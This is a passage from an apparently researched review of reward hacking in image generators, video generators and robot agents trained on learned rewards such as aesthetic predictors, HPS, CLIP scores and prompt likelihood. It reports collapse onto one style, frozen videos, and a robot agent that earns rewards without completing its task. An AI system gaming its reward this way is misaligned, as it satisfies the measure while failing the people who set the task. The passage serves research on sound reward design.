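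LLaVA wrote a description instead of assigning a probability to the prompt, so that reward was not a likelihood. But lettering that makes a model write "six" should usually also raise the probability it gives to "six", so the turtles are the closest early precedent for this failure with prompt likelihood. They are a single published example from a 2023 model, with no figure for how often the failure happened.

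In the compressibility run, the generator removed backgrounds and smoothed whatever was left. Images that compress well also tend to have high densities, so a generator rewarded for output likelihood might do the same. The run produced these images without a special sampler. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, got the same plain backgrounds and soft foregrounds with a different training method. Still, file size and density are only correlated, and training could find images where the correlation fails.

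For the other runs, Black and colleagues published pictures from the last version of each generator before its images began to deteriorate, which they picked by hand. These pictures show what the method can do when someone monitors training, but they give little evidence of what happens if nobody stops it.

### Collapse onto one picture

DRaFT, a method from Clark and colleagues, trains a small set of added weights by passing the reward's gradient back through the last denoising steps, often only the final one. It raised aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO, based on corrected results that Black's team supplied because a bug had affected its original aesthetic reward. On the same 45 animals, the images improved at first, but eventually the generator made nearly the same high-scoring picture every time. Randomly switching off up to 95% of the aesthetic network's units during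 training did not prevent this, so the collapse probably didn't depend on a quirk in a few units.

Clark and colleagues take such a collapse as a sign that the reward is deficient. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) instead offers a proof that maximising expected reward itself causes the collapse. Average reward is highest when every sample has the highest possible score. If one good picture of a cat scores 7.40 and another 7.41, the optimal generator makes only the second, even if the scores are perfectly accurate.

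Both positions seem right, but they explain different problems. Maximisation explains why variety disappears, but it takes a fault in the reward to explain why the remaining picture would be ugly or wrong. All likelihood rewards should therefore reduce variety too, unless something outside the reward, such as a KL penalty, counteracts the loss. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), named after a distribution that puts all its probability on one point, treats the collapse as a general problem of training on rewards.

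Clark and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with HPSv2, a version of the HPS preference model, as the reward, and the pictures became more colourful but less like photographs. Training raised the generator's average HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.354, while seven other generators, from GLIDE to SDXL, averaged between 0.236 and 0.279. HPSv2 was trained on human choices between ordinary generators' images, so there was little reason to trust its scores so far above that range.

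When the team trained on PickScore instead, the HPSv2 score rose only to 0.287, a gain about a fifth as large as the one from training on HPSv2. Both scores come from the same CLIP model, fine-tuned on different sets of human choices. Some of the other four fifths of the gain may be real improvement that PickScore doesn't measure, but much of it is probably specific to HPSv2.

Few groups have trained a generator on the plain CLIP score alone, and most of the evidence on CLIP-like rewards concerns preference models. Clark and colleagues tried the plain score in a small test with the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes". The scores rose, but after many steps the images got worse. In a larger run on the CLIP score by Ba and colleagues, the generator's GenEval score fell steeply.

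Training on these scores can make a generator follow prompts better. After training on a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor, DRaFT's generator almost always drew a raccoon washing dishes when prompted to, up from less than half the time before. It also sometimes drew elaborate pictures when the prompt asked for a simple one. Clark and colleagues thought a strong captioning model might be a better reward for matching the prompt, which is close to the idea behind prompt likelihood.

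### What the aesthetic predictor likes

The drawings and paintings in these runs resemble the kinds of art the predictor scores highly. Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and only 177 scored 6.5 or more, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. Nothing from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania scored that high. In another collection, mostly of modern Western art, cityscapes, portraits and landscapes made up 39% of the images but 73% of those above 6.5. None of 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6 or more.

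Clark and colleagues had got much the same result by searching for phrases that raised the aesthetic score when added to a prompt. The best they found described a "stunning beautiful oil painting" with "golden hour light".

The audit also found that web images whose captions mention women were more likely than chance to score above 6.5, while those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. A generator trained on the predictor could show the same tendency when a prompt doesn't specify whom to depict, though nobody tested for this in these runs. The association may partly come from which websites the images are on, since many high-scoring images come from sites where artists and photographers show their work.

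The predictor's training data is part of the explanation. Its largest source, the photography contest, recorded every vote on each image. The study that collected these votes found that voters disagreed most about unconventional photographs and gave lower scores in contests on themes such as fear. The predictor learned only the average vote, so it cannot distinguish a picture that divides people from one that leaves everyone indifferent. Training a generator to raise this score therefore encourages it to avoid strange and gloomy images.

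### One generator under four rewards

Hong and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. They trained the one-billion- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, an open model that generates images token by token, for about 3,000 steps. One run used HPS as the reward. Another used Grounding DINO, an object detector, to check for the things the prompt mentions. A third used ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and a fourth combined HPS with the detector. ORM's score comes from the probabilities of particular answer tokens, so the ORM run is close to training on answer-token probability, though with a specially trained judge.

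Training on each reward raised its own score and those of similar measures, but mostly lowered the others. Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores and lowered the detector and ORM scores. In the smaller model, the measurements began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector or ORM had roughly the opposite effect on the scores. Combining the rewards gave steadier, more moderate gains.

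PickScore, UnifiedReward (a vision-language model that grades images) and VQAScore showed no consistent rise under any of the rewards. VQAScore is an answer-token probability, so the changes that raised the HPS or detector reward did not generally raise this kind of likelihood. This makes VQAScore a useful check on the other rewards, but it doesn't show that VQAScore is safe to train on, because training on it would favor different changes.

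The rewards also changed how the images looked. HPS produced vivid backgrounds and saturated colours, even when combined with the detector. The detector and ORM produced bare scenes with the requested objects in the middle. Under every reward, the team also found distorted structures, such as misshapen tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

To see why no reward had prevented the distortions, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair shared a prompt, but only one had visible defects. The table shows how often each scoring model gave the image without defects the higher score, counting a tie as half.

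| Scoring model | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS performed at about chance, and the aesthetic predictor did worse. The detector and ORM had similar accuracies to HPS, but this was because they gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs. When their scores differed, they were right about three-quarters of the time. In GRPO, images with equal rewards get equal advantages, so these two would mostly neither encourage nor discourage distortions. The aesthetic predictor might encourage them, although the two images in a pair could also differ in other ways that affect their scores.

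The team's own ArtifactReward is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL, an ordinary vision-language model, gives to an answer token when asked about artifacts in an image. The team kept the model's weights fixed and improved only the question. An automatic procedure repeatedly examined the model's mistakes, rewrote the question and kept the best versions. The final version is longer, mentions odd lighting and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate surrealism. The team tuned it on about 200 images, and if some of those were also in the test pairs, the 0.80 overstates how well the reward works.

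### Better benchmark scores with the same distortions

On WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates images for consistency with the prompt, realism and beauty, all four rewards raised the smaller Janus-Pro's overall score, from 0.278 to between 0.329 and 0.379. Even its realism score rose, from 0.355 to 0.452 when HPS was the reward. A run that improves a held-out measure this much is hard to call reward hacking by the usual definition.

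The larger model did not benefit in the same way. HPS lowered its overall score from 0.469 to 0.451 and its realism from 0.547 to 0.475. The detector also lowered realism but left the overall score unchanged. ORM and the combination both raised the two scores. A weak generator can probably gain a lot from a flawed reward because so much about its pictures needs improving, while a better one has less to gain. WISE is also not especially sensitive to distortion, since consistency with the prompt makes up 70% of the overall score.

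Neither model's score on EvalAlign, which rates how faithful images are to reality, changed by more than 0.03 under any of the four rewards. ArtifactReward's score also did not rise meaningfully during these runs. The evidence for structural failure mostly shows that training did not remove distortions. It is much weaker evidence that training caused them, and Janus-Pro already produced distorted images before training.

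For the larger model trained on HPS, adding ArtifactReward to the reward raised realism on WISE from 0.475 to 0.661 and EvalAlign's score from 0.854 to 1.068. WISE's beauty rating fell from 0.653 to 0.582, probably because the colours were less exaggerated. These results are encouraging for answer-token probability, at least as one part of a reward. But all the ratings came from other models, not people. ArtifactReward was also always combined with another reward, so the runs don't show how a generator would behave if ArtifactReward were its only reward.

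### When people judge the results

In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings. They used several methods to train FLUX.1-dev, a much stronger generator than Stable Diffusion 1.4, with HPS as the reward. Five annotators then rated the images for each of 500 prompts. In the table below, DanceGRPO is a version of GRPO for image and video generators, and SRPO is the team's own method.

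| Training method | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval | Rated excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 0.678 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 0.656 | 3.1% |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.178 | 0.636 | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 0.585 | 3.7% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.118 | 0.665 | 29.4% |

ReFL, DRaFT and DanceGRPO all raised HPS, but in each case fewer images received the top rating than before training, though DRaFT's drop is small enough to be chance. PickScore and ImageReward also rose, although neither was the reward, so a developer who used them as held-out measures would have concluded that training had worked. GenEval, which relies on an object detector, fell.

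SRPO scores each image twice, once with words such as "realistic photo" added to the prompt and once with words such as "CG render", and rewards the difference. It greatly improved human ratings without raising HPS. Shen and colleagues had a stake in SRPO doing well, and they implemented the ReFL and DRaFT baselines themselves. Even so, the result suggests that HPS no longer measured what people cared about for a generator this good.

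In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the same generator on HPS and raised the score much more. DanceGRPO took it from 0.310 to 0.361, and Flow-GRPO, a similar method, took it to 0.367. GenEval fell from 0.663 to about 0.52 in both runs. The aesthetic predictor's score also fell, whereas it had risen in Shen and colleagues' DanceGRPO run. The setups differed, but the most likely reason is that Chen and colleagues' runs optimized HPS further. If so, related scores rise together at first and later diverge, and an early rise in a held-out score gives little assurance that it will hold up as training continues.

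In Chen and colleagues' runs, the plain CLIP score also fell, from 0.315 to 0.293 and 0.283, even though HPS is a fine-tuned CLIP model. So an image that exploits one network may not necessarily exploit another, even a closely related one. Colour biases also differ between rewards. Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish tones, PickScore to purple images and ImageReward to overexposed ones. These results make it reasonable to expect some such bias in a new reward, but not to predict which one.

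The images also became less varied. Chen and colleagues wrote 3,200 prompts that ask for particular kinds of faces, art styles, layouts and lighting. After Flow-GRPO training, a measure of how many styles the generator covered fell from 0.179 to 0.044. Different prompts produced almost identical faces, and prompts for black-and-white pictures produced images with the generator's usual look. The generator was failing to follow part of the prompt, which goes beyond producing similar images for the same prompt.

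### Small differences and large letters

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports a run in which the HPSv2 score kept rising even as the images abruptly collapsed into severe over-saturation around step 160. The paper attributes this partly to how GRPO computes advantages, which is to divide each reward's distance from its group's mean by the group's standard deviation. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.02 early in training, an image scoring 0.04 above the mean gets an advantage of 2. If the images later become alike and the standard deviation falls to 0.001, an image scoring only 0.002 above the mean gets the same advantage. A slight flaw in the reward can then affect training as much as a real improvement did earlier.

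UnifiedReward's scores varied more within each group than HPSv2's, and it failed later, as this explanation predicts. The same arithmetic applies to any reward, including a likelihood, when the images in a group score almost the same.

Rewards for legible text produced another kind of failure. In Flow-GRPO training reported in *GDRO* (2026), the reward came from a text-reading program that checked the lettering the prompt had asked for. The generator made the letters larger and straighter until they dominated the picture, and the reward reached its maximum of 1.0. The images lost detail and followed the rest of the prompt less closely. A user study found that quality and agreement with the prompt had already declined. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) reports the same growth of lettering in another run, until the generator was optimized only for correct text. It attributes much of the problem to a part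 of the training algorithm that no longer properly limited the size of each update.

### Which failures recur

These failures fall into four broad kinds.

| Kind | What the generator did | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Made bare scenes with easily recognised objects | Hong and colleagues; *Reward Score Matching* |
| Shortcut | Gave an animal another animal's texture | Clark and colleagues |
| Typographic | Wrote a number instead of drawing it | Black and colleagues |
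| Typographic | Enlarged requested lettering until it took over | *GDRO*; *GRPO-Guard* |
| Stylistic | Made saturated, glossy or painterly images, often all alike | Black, Clark, Hong, Shen, Chen and their colleagues; *Pref-GRPO* |
| Structural | Left or made distorted bodies and objects | Hong and colleagues |
| Structural | Covered images with stripes or grids | *GRPO-Guard*; Shen and colleagues |

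Stylistic failure is by far the best established failure. It appears with Stable Diffusion, Janus-Pro and FLUX, whether training uses policy gradients or the reward's gradient directly. It is also the failure most closely tied to rewards trained on human taste. Prompt likelihood is not trained on ratings of beauty, so it may not reward saturated colour, but it can still reward a style that is easier to recognise, as with the cartoons in the LLaVA run.

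Rewards that check for objects have produced bare scenes more than once. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) trained a generator with GenEval's detector as the reward and found that PickScore fell late in training, which the paper attributes to the detector favouring simple, unambiguous images. The CLIP score rose in the same run, so the generator had probably also become better at following prompts. ORM led to similar scenes, so it seems fair to expect the same failure from answer-token probability when the question is only whether the image matches the prompt.

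The borrowed textures come from a single experiment, in which Clark and colleagues tried to fool a classifier by rewarding the generator when ResNet-50 labelled its pictures of mice as cats. The generator kept the shape of a mouse but gave it a cat-like texture. Tests on fixed images had already shown that this classifier relies on texture over shape.

Hong and colleagues found distorted bodies and objects under all their rewards and in both model sizes, but this is a single study of one family of generators. In other work, *GRPO-Guard* shows horizontal and vertical stripes after DanceGRPO training, and Shen and colleagues got grid-like patterns when they used their method to encourage a cyberpunk style. They attribute the patterns to the rarity of the word "cyberpunk" in HPS's training data, which they say left the reward model with a poor representation of the style.

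The noise from rewarding incompressibility, seen in two studies, belongs to none of these kinds, since the reward measured exactly what it was supposed to. When Clark and colleagues optimized the same reward too far, their images filled with fine texture and lost their meaning, and one showed an octopus with more than eight arms.

The turtle run is the only example of a generator writing words in place of what it should have drawn, even though words on a sticky note can strongly mislead CLIP. Such cases are probably rare because training can increase saturation or blur in small steps from any picture, whereas hardly any ordinary samples contain the words of their prompt for training to reinforce. The older generators could also barely spell, although even misspelt lettering earned a reward in the turtle run. Newer generators write legibly, so they are more likely to produce lettering that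 training then reinforces.

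## Training runs: video generators and robots rewarded by scores of frames

The simplest way to reward a generated video is to score its frames with an image model and average the results. Developers have done this with HPS, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. Robotics researchers do something similar when they use CLIP to compare camera frames with a written goal. This kind of reward has the same weaknesses as the image score, and it also doesn't measure how one frame leads to the next.

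### Why a still clip can score well

Suppose the prompt is "a dog running on a beach" and the clip has four frames. In the first, the dog is sharp and in mid-stride, and the frame scores 0.30. In the other three, the dog is slightly blurred, facing away or partly out of the picture, and the scores are 0.26, 0.24 and 0.28. The average is 0.27. A second clip shows the first frame four times, so nothing moves, but its average is higher, at 0.30.

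The same holds for any clip. If $r(i_k,c)$ is the score of frame $i_k$ for the prompt $c$, then

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} r(i_k,c) \;\le\; \max_k\, r(i_k,c),$$

and the right-hand side is the score of a clip that repeats its best frame throughout. Freezing a clip on its best frame therefore never lowers the reward. The order of the frames doesn't matter either. The moving clip would still average 0.27 if its frames ran backwards or in random order, so the reward does nothing to discourage jerks and flicker.

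Training might never reach a completely still clip, but a generator could approach one gradually, as with blur, by making the dog move a little less each time. The argument extends beyond CLIP to any likelihood that a developer computes for each frame separately and then averages.

### Early runs with image scores

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *InstructVideo*, trained ModelScope, an open text-to-video model, with HPSv2 as the reward. When they scored the frames densely, motion became less continuous, so they divided each 16-frame clip into four segments and scored one random frame from each. Shapes still twitched and colours flickered, so they also reduced each frame's weight by a factor of 2.7 for every frame it was from the middle of the clip. On average, this puts about 98% of the total weight on the two middle segments, so the first and last quarters of the clip barely affect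 the reward.

Two annotators preferred the quality of the trained model's clips 75.5% of the time and the original model's 9.0% of the time. The evidence on motion is weaker because it consists of example clips, not measurements of movement. Yuan and colleagues also describe the problem as jerkiness, not stillness.

*Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients* (Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues, 2024) introduces VADER, which passes the gradients of frame scores back into the video generator. VADER raised the average aesthetic score on training prompts from 4.61 to 7.31, while DDPO reached only 4.63. People preferred VADER's clips to ModelScope's 79% of the time for quality and 61% of the time for matching the prompt. The team recognised that rewarding individual frames could produce identical or incoherent frames. They did not see this happen, and they suggest that the generator's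 original training prevented it. Because the score rose so much, this result is a counterexample to the idea that frame scores always freeze a video. However, the paper reports no measure of motion, and a moderate loss of movement is easy to miss by eye.

One VADER run rewarded the generator with the probability that a video classifier, which takes in the whole clip, assigned to the action in the prompt. This probability rose from 0.14 to 0.79. For "a person eating donuts", the classifier had often labelled earlier clips as baking cookies. The trained generator made the face more visible and added colours and sprinkles to the doughnut. So even a reward that takes motion into account can rise through changes in appearance, if those are enough to tell one action from another.

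*Reward-Forcing* (2026) provides the most direct test of frame scores, comparing two ways of applying ImageReward to a video generator. Scoring random frames instead of only the last one cut the motion degree by more than 10 percentage points. The paper attributes the drop to ImageReward's focus on the texture of a single frame and how well that frame matches the text. This fits the argument about still clips, since a reward on the last frame alone leaves the earlier frames free to differ from it.

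### Rewards trained on videos

One remedy is to learn a reward from people's judgements of whole clips. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 108,000 clips from twelve video generators. Annotators compared the clips in 182,000 pairs, judging visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the prompt separately. The resulting model, VideoReward (called VideoAlign in later papers), is a small vision-language model that gives a score for each of the three. On clips from recent generators, its motion score agreed with people 74.7% of the time, excluding ties. VideoScore, an earlier model trained mostly on older clips, agreed 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing.

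Liu and colleagues then used VideoReward to rank pairs of clips and trained a generator to prefer the higher-ranked one. Their first version varied the strength of the KL penalty with the noise level. By VideoReward's scores, this version's clips beat the original model's on visual quality 88% of the time and on motion quality 91% of the time, but on agreement with the prompt only 28% of the time. The total on VBench, a standard video benchmark, fell from 83.19 to 80.90. The team calls this reward hacking. With a constant penalty, the clips won on all three scores and the VBench total rose to 83.41. The published results do not show how much the clips moved.

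Agreement with the prompt probably fell because VideoReward's visual and motion scores cannot penalise a clip for ignoring the prompt. VideoReward computes both scores before it processes the prompt, so that the text cannot affect a clip's quality rating. When the team steered the generator with these two scores alone, the clips beat ordinary ones on agreement with the prompt only 27% of the time.

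Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, nevertheless used this pair of scores for text-to-video training, dropping the third because it was unstable. Training raised the visual quality score of HunyuanVideo, a large open model, from 4.51 to 7.03 and its motion quality score from 1.37 to 3.85. With SkyReels, a model that animates a starting image, they rewarded only motion quality and raised it by 91%. Human artists preferred the trained models' outputs in tests with 200 prompts per model.

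In the HunyuanVideo runs, training became unstable and always led to reward hacking when the clips in a GRPO group started from different noise. Xue and colleagues therefore started every clip in a group from the same noise. They did not report a measure of how much the clips moved, and a higher motion quality score is poor evidence that they moved more.

### When the motion disappears

VBench's Dynamic Degree is the percentage of clips with substantial movement. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare three mixtures of rewards on Wan2.1, an open generator with 1.3 billion parameters. The first mixture contains all three VideoAlign scores, and the second replaces the visual quality score with HPSv3. The third adds a reward for movement based on optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture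 shifts between frames.

| Reward | Dynamic Degree | VBench overall |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.17 | 76.02 |
| VideoAlign | 2.78 | 71.04 |
| VideoAlign text and motion scores, HPSv3 | 5.56 | 80.39 |
| The same, with the movement reward | 75.00 | 84.13 |

Two of the three runs produced almost nothing but still clips, so this failure has been documented in practice as well as argued for in theory. Both rewards included a motion quality score, which did not prevent the failure. The second run is more worrying because its overall benchmark result improved by more than four points.

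Some of the recovery in the last row comes from training on something very close to the test, since Dynamic Degree also relies on optical flow. The recovery shows that the clips moved again, but not that they moved well. These runs also had no penalty for drifting from the original model, which may have made the collapse worse.

A movement reward doesn't always work either. Choi and colleagues used the same mixture to train SkyReels with two other methods, and its Dynamic Degree fell from 64.63 to 47.56 with one and 51.22 with the other. Their own method raised it to 72.36.

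Wan2.1 trained with DanceGRPO has a reported Dynamic Degree of 58.33, a figure reprinted from another paper. The original model scores 54.17 or 65.28 depending on how it is sampled, so motion evidently did not collapse in that run, though it may have declined a little.

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, found a slower decline in the same generator with a different kind of reward. Their reward model scores the compressed, half-finished video inside the generator without decoding it into frames. They trained the reward model on pairs of better and worse videos, then kept it fixed. Over 1,000 steps the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while Dynamic Degree fell from 68.06 to 27.78 and imaging quality from 67.91 to 64.23. VBench's score for keeping the subject's appearance consistent throughout the clip rose from 96.35 to 97.59. Consistency is easy when nothing moves, which helps explain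 how a benchmark total can hide the loss of motion.

In two other runs, the team kept updating the reward model during training but left out some of the safeguards in their final method. Motion increased at first. In one run, Dynamic Degree was 83.72 after 350 steps, well above the original model's, but had fallen to 16.67 100 steps later, so an early check on motion would not have revealed the problem.

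*Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) reports a third case. Training an editing model on a composite reward cut motion by 61% on clips with genuine movement, while the CLIP score for agreement with the text improved. The paper also tested scores on clips with tampered motion. A motion quality score usually favoured the wrong clip, agreeing with the majority of human judges in only 23% of comparisons. A new reward model with a separate input for changes between frames agreed 87% of the time, and training on it kept motion near its starting level. Better examples alone were not enough, since further training without that input left the detection of subtle tampering at 47%.

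The collapsed runs do not fit the simple argument about averages well. VideoAlign takes several frames together as input, and Su and colleagues' reward takes the compressed video, yet the runs trained on these rewards lost far more motion than the ImageReward run did. Frame-by-frame scoring can therefore lead to still clips, but so can other kinds of scoring.

A likely reason is that video generators make many of their visible mistakes when depicting movement. VideoReward's instructions list six aspects of motion quality. A clip that hardly moves can do well on five of them (stability, naturalness, smoothness, clean edges and clarity) and lose some credit only on the sixth, the amount of movement. The image generators that learned to draw bare scenes with one clear object avoided errors in a similar way.

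Prompt likelihood could also reward stillness, even if the vision-language model receives every frame. Take the prompt "a brown dog runs along a beach at sunset", with one token per word. Suppose freezing the clip halves the probability of "runs", which lowers the reward by 0.69 nats, but the sharper picture makes each of the other eight words 10% more probable, which raises it by 0.76. The frozen clip then gets the higher reward. A still photograph of a dog in mid-stride may lower the probability of "runs" by less than half. None of the training runs above used prompt likelihood, so they don't test this.

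A fairly simple measurement can reveal the loss of motion in videos, while distorted hands in images are much harder to count. But the two most detailed video studies, one by Choi and colleagues and the other by Su and colleagues, used the same small generator, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to larger ones.

### Robots and simulated agents

*Wan-R1* (2026) trained a video generator to show an agent finding its way through a maze, and used the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL to judge whether the maze had been solved. The generator learned to show the agent moving confidently along plausible but incorrect paths. Training was stable with rule-based rewards that gave credit for each correct part of the path. The judge's task is close to the question behind answer-token probability, and its errors were about whether the maze had been solved, not about picture quality.

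The same problem arises in training robots. Usually, a camera or simulator supplies an image at each step, and the reward is the CLIP score between that image and a written goal. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used this method to train a simulated humanoid on tasks such as kneeling and doing the splits. The humanoid learned most of the attempted tasks with little or no adjustment of the prompts, and larger CLIP models gave much better rewards. The researchers also used a second prompt, which described the robot without the goal, to remove parts of the goal's vector unrelated to the task. This brought the score closer to the true reward.

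These are mostly poses, and a single image is enough to show whether a humanoid is kneeling. The success is good evidence that CLIP can recognise a pose well enough to be used to train it, but much weaker evidence that CLIP would work for tasks in which the order of events matters or a nearly finished job looks like a finished one.

*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) also reports success. It trained one agent to pursue thousands of written goals, using rewards from an unmodified CLIP model. The true reward rose along with the CLIP-based one, and no reward hacking appeared within the training budget. As with the image generators, longer training might have changed that result. The paper also mentions VIPER, which instead rewards agents with the likelihood from a video-prediction model.

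Problems usually begin with false positives, where the reward model scores an unfinished task as complete. An agent that acts over time can exploit these more thoroughly than an image generator can, because it can stay where the error occurs. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, and the agent earns 1 for every step at which the task appears finished. Fitting a nut onto a peg takes 60 steps, so the agent earns 40. Moving the nut in front of the peg, where it looks fitted from the camera, takes only 10 steps, so the agent can hold it there and earn 90, more than twice as much, without ever fitting it.

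*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) documents a failure on Assemble-Nut, a robot benchmark task. A vision-language model received the observations and the instruction and returned a reward of one or zero. It often returned a one before the task was complete. An agent trained on these rewards earned many of them but never completed the task. This is the clearest robot example of reward hacking here, but it comes from a single task and a general-purpose prompt, which the paper later improves using demonstrations.

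False positives also appear with CLIP-style similarity scores. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) altered the pairing of instructions and recorded behaviour in three game environments, and found that the altered pairs still scored highly. It then simulated specific kinds of reward error, including one that gave credit for later instructions even if the agent had not carried out the earlier ones, much as an average over frames ignores their order. False positives slowed learning considerably, and did more harm than giving no reward for following instructions. Unlike a missed success, which only withholds encouragement, a false positive encourages the wrong behaviour. Robots may produce different errors from those in these games.

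*FuRL* (2024) attributes much of the inaccuracy of rewards on robot tasks to distribution shift, since the scenes differ from the images the vision-language models were trained on. Inaccurate rewards can mislead the agent or stop it from exploring. A larger model can reduce the problem, as the humanoid results suggest, but according to the paper it probably would not eliminate the problem unless developers adapt the model to the task.

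## Training runs: image generators rewarded by prompt likelihood

Given the failures under CLIP-like scores, a generator trained on prompt likelihood might write its prompts on its pictures, remove detail from its scenes or produce only one easily recognised style. At least four groups have trained image generators on this reward, with largely favourable results. In all four cases, the generators became better at following prompts, as measured by benchmarks not used in the reward. But the groups measured little else, so they could have missed many of the failures that occurred with CLIP-like scores.

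Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used prompt likelihood to train an image generator in *Reinforcing Multimodal Understanding and Generation with Dual Self-rewards*, ten months before PromptEcho (April 2026), which Liu and colleagues describe as the first method to do so. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced a version called GvU in *Learning to Generate via Understanding* in March 2026, and SpectraReward followed in July. Huang and colleagues mention that the 2021 generator CogView used caption likelihood to rank its own images, though not to train on them.

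### How the reward works

To compute prompt likelihood, a developer usually freezes a vision-language model's weights, feeds it the image followed by the prompt's tokens, and records the probability it gives each token. The model can process all the tokens in one pass. It doesn't write its own description of the image, as it normally would, so there is no random sampling, and the same image and prompt always get the same reward.

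SpectraReward mostly leaves out PromptEcho's request for a description, because Huang and colleagues found that the request barely changed the ranking of images made for the same prompt. GvU takes the exponential of the average log-probability, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities and leaves the ranking unchanged.

The end-of-text token can penalise detailed pictures. It often gets a very low probability, so it weighs heavily in the average. Suppose its log-probability is −4 for a plain picture of two cats on a red sofa and −6 for a detailed one. Averaged over six prompt tokens and the end token, this difference lowers the detailed picture's reward by 2/7, or 0.29. Using the probabilities from the earlier example, drawing five cats instead of two would lower the reward by 0.33, so a richer background would be penalised almost as heavily as a wrong count.

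Huang and colleagues therefore leave the end token out. This made less difference than the example suggests. It raised their GenEval score from 88.5 to 89.5 but lowered their score for short prompts on TIIF-Bench, a benchmark of detailed instructions, from 85.5 to 85.1.

The same team tried standardising each token's log-probability across the images in a group before averaging, so that a mismatch on one word would still affect the score for a long prompt. This gives a word like "a" about as much influence as "guitar", even though "a" hardly depends on the picture. With this change, the score for long TIIF-Bench prompts fell from 84.3 to 82.1. Gentler versions gave no consistent benefit either, so SpectraReward keeps the plain average.

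### Gains in following prompts

The table shows GenEval scores before and after training, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Study | Generator | Model that scored the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong, Zhang and colleagues | Janus-Pro, 7 billion parameters | The generator itself | 79 | 84 |
| Pan and colleagues | X-Omni | The generator itself | 68 | 81 |
| Liu and colleagues | Z-Image | Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 75 | 82 |
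| Liu and colleagues | Qwen-Image-2512 | Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 74 | 79 |
| Huang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 79.8 | 85.7 |
| Huang and colleagues | BAGEL | Qwen3-VL, 30 billion | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| Huang and colleagues | BAGEL | The generator itself | 84.0 | 89.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | Z-Image | Qwen3-VL, 30 billion | 81.9 | 91.0 |

Only comparisons within each row are reliable. Z-Image's starting score is 75 in one study and 81.9 in another, so the groups must have run the benchmark differently.

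The gains extend beyond GenEval. To train Z-Image, Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-VL caption about 100,000 images, typically in 200 to 400 words each. Z-Image then generated new images from the captions, and Qwen3-VL supplied the reward. For another 2,000 captions, Gemini 3 Flash compared Z-Image's images from before and after training. It preferred the trained version 61.5% of the time and the original 34.7%, a net win rate of +26.8 points. The net win rate for Qwen-Image-2512 was +16.2 points.

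These captions came from the reward model, so they suit this reward unusually well. On TIIF-Bench, which is more independent, Z-Image's score rose from 84.9 to 88.5 for short prompts and from 83.2 to 88.9 for long ones. Qwen-Image-2512 gained only 0.6 points on short prompts overall, and its score fell from 84.5 to 79.1 on short prompts that combined an object's attributes with its relations to other objects.

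Huang and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 directly on the GenEval benchmark score. The model then scored 92.8 on GenEval, compared with 85.7 after training on prompt likelihood, but prompt likelihood gave better results on all four other measures. For example, it raised the score for long TIIF-Bench prompts from 73.2 to 84.6, while the GenEval reward raised it only to 75.3. Such broad gains would be hard to explain if the generator had mainly found tricks that worked on one scoring model.

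Strong generators also improved, whereas in the HPS experiment the larger Janus-Pro got worse. On GenEval2, a newer benchmark meant to correct for changes since the original, Z-Image rose from 30.6 to 49.7 and Qwen-Image from 32.4 to 60.1.

GvU's improvements were less even on GenEval++, which has more complex prompts. X-Omni's overall score rose from 0.282 to 0.404. Its score for prompts about both position and number rose from 0.150 to 0.525, but its score for prompts about number alone fell from 0.500 to 0.400.

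### Asking the same model for a verdict

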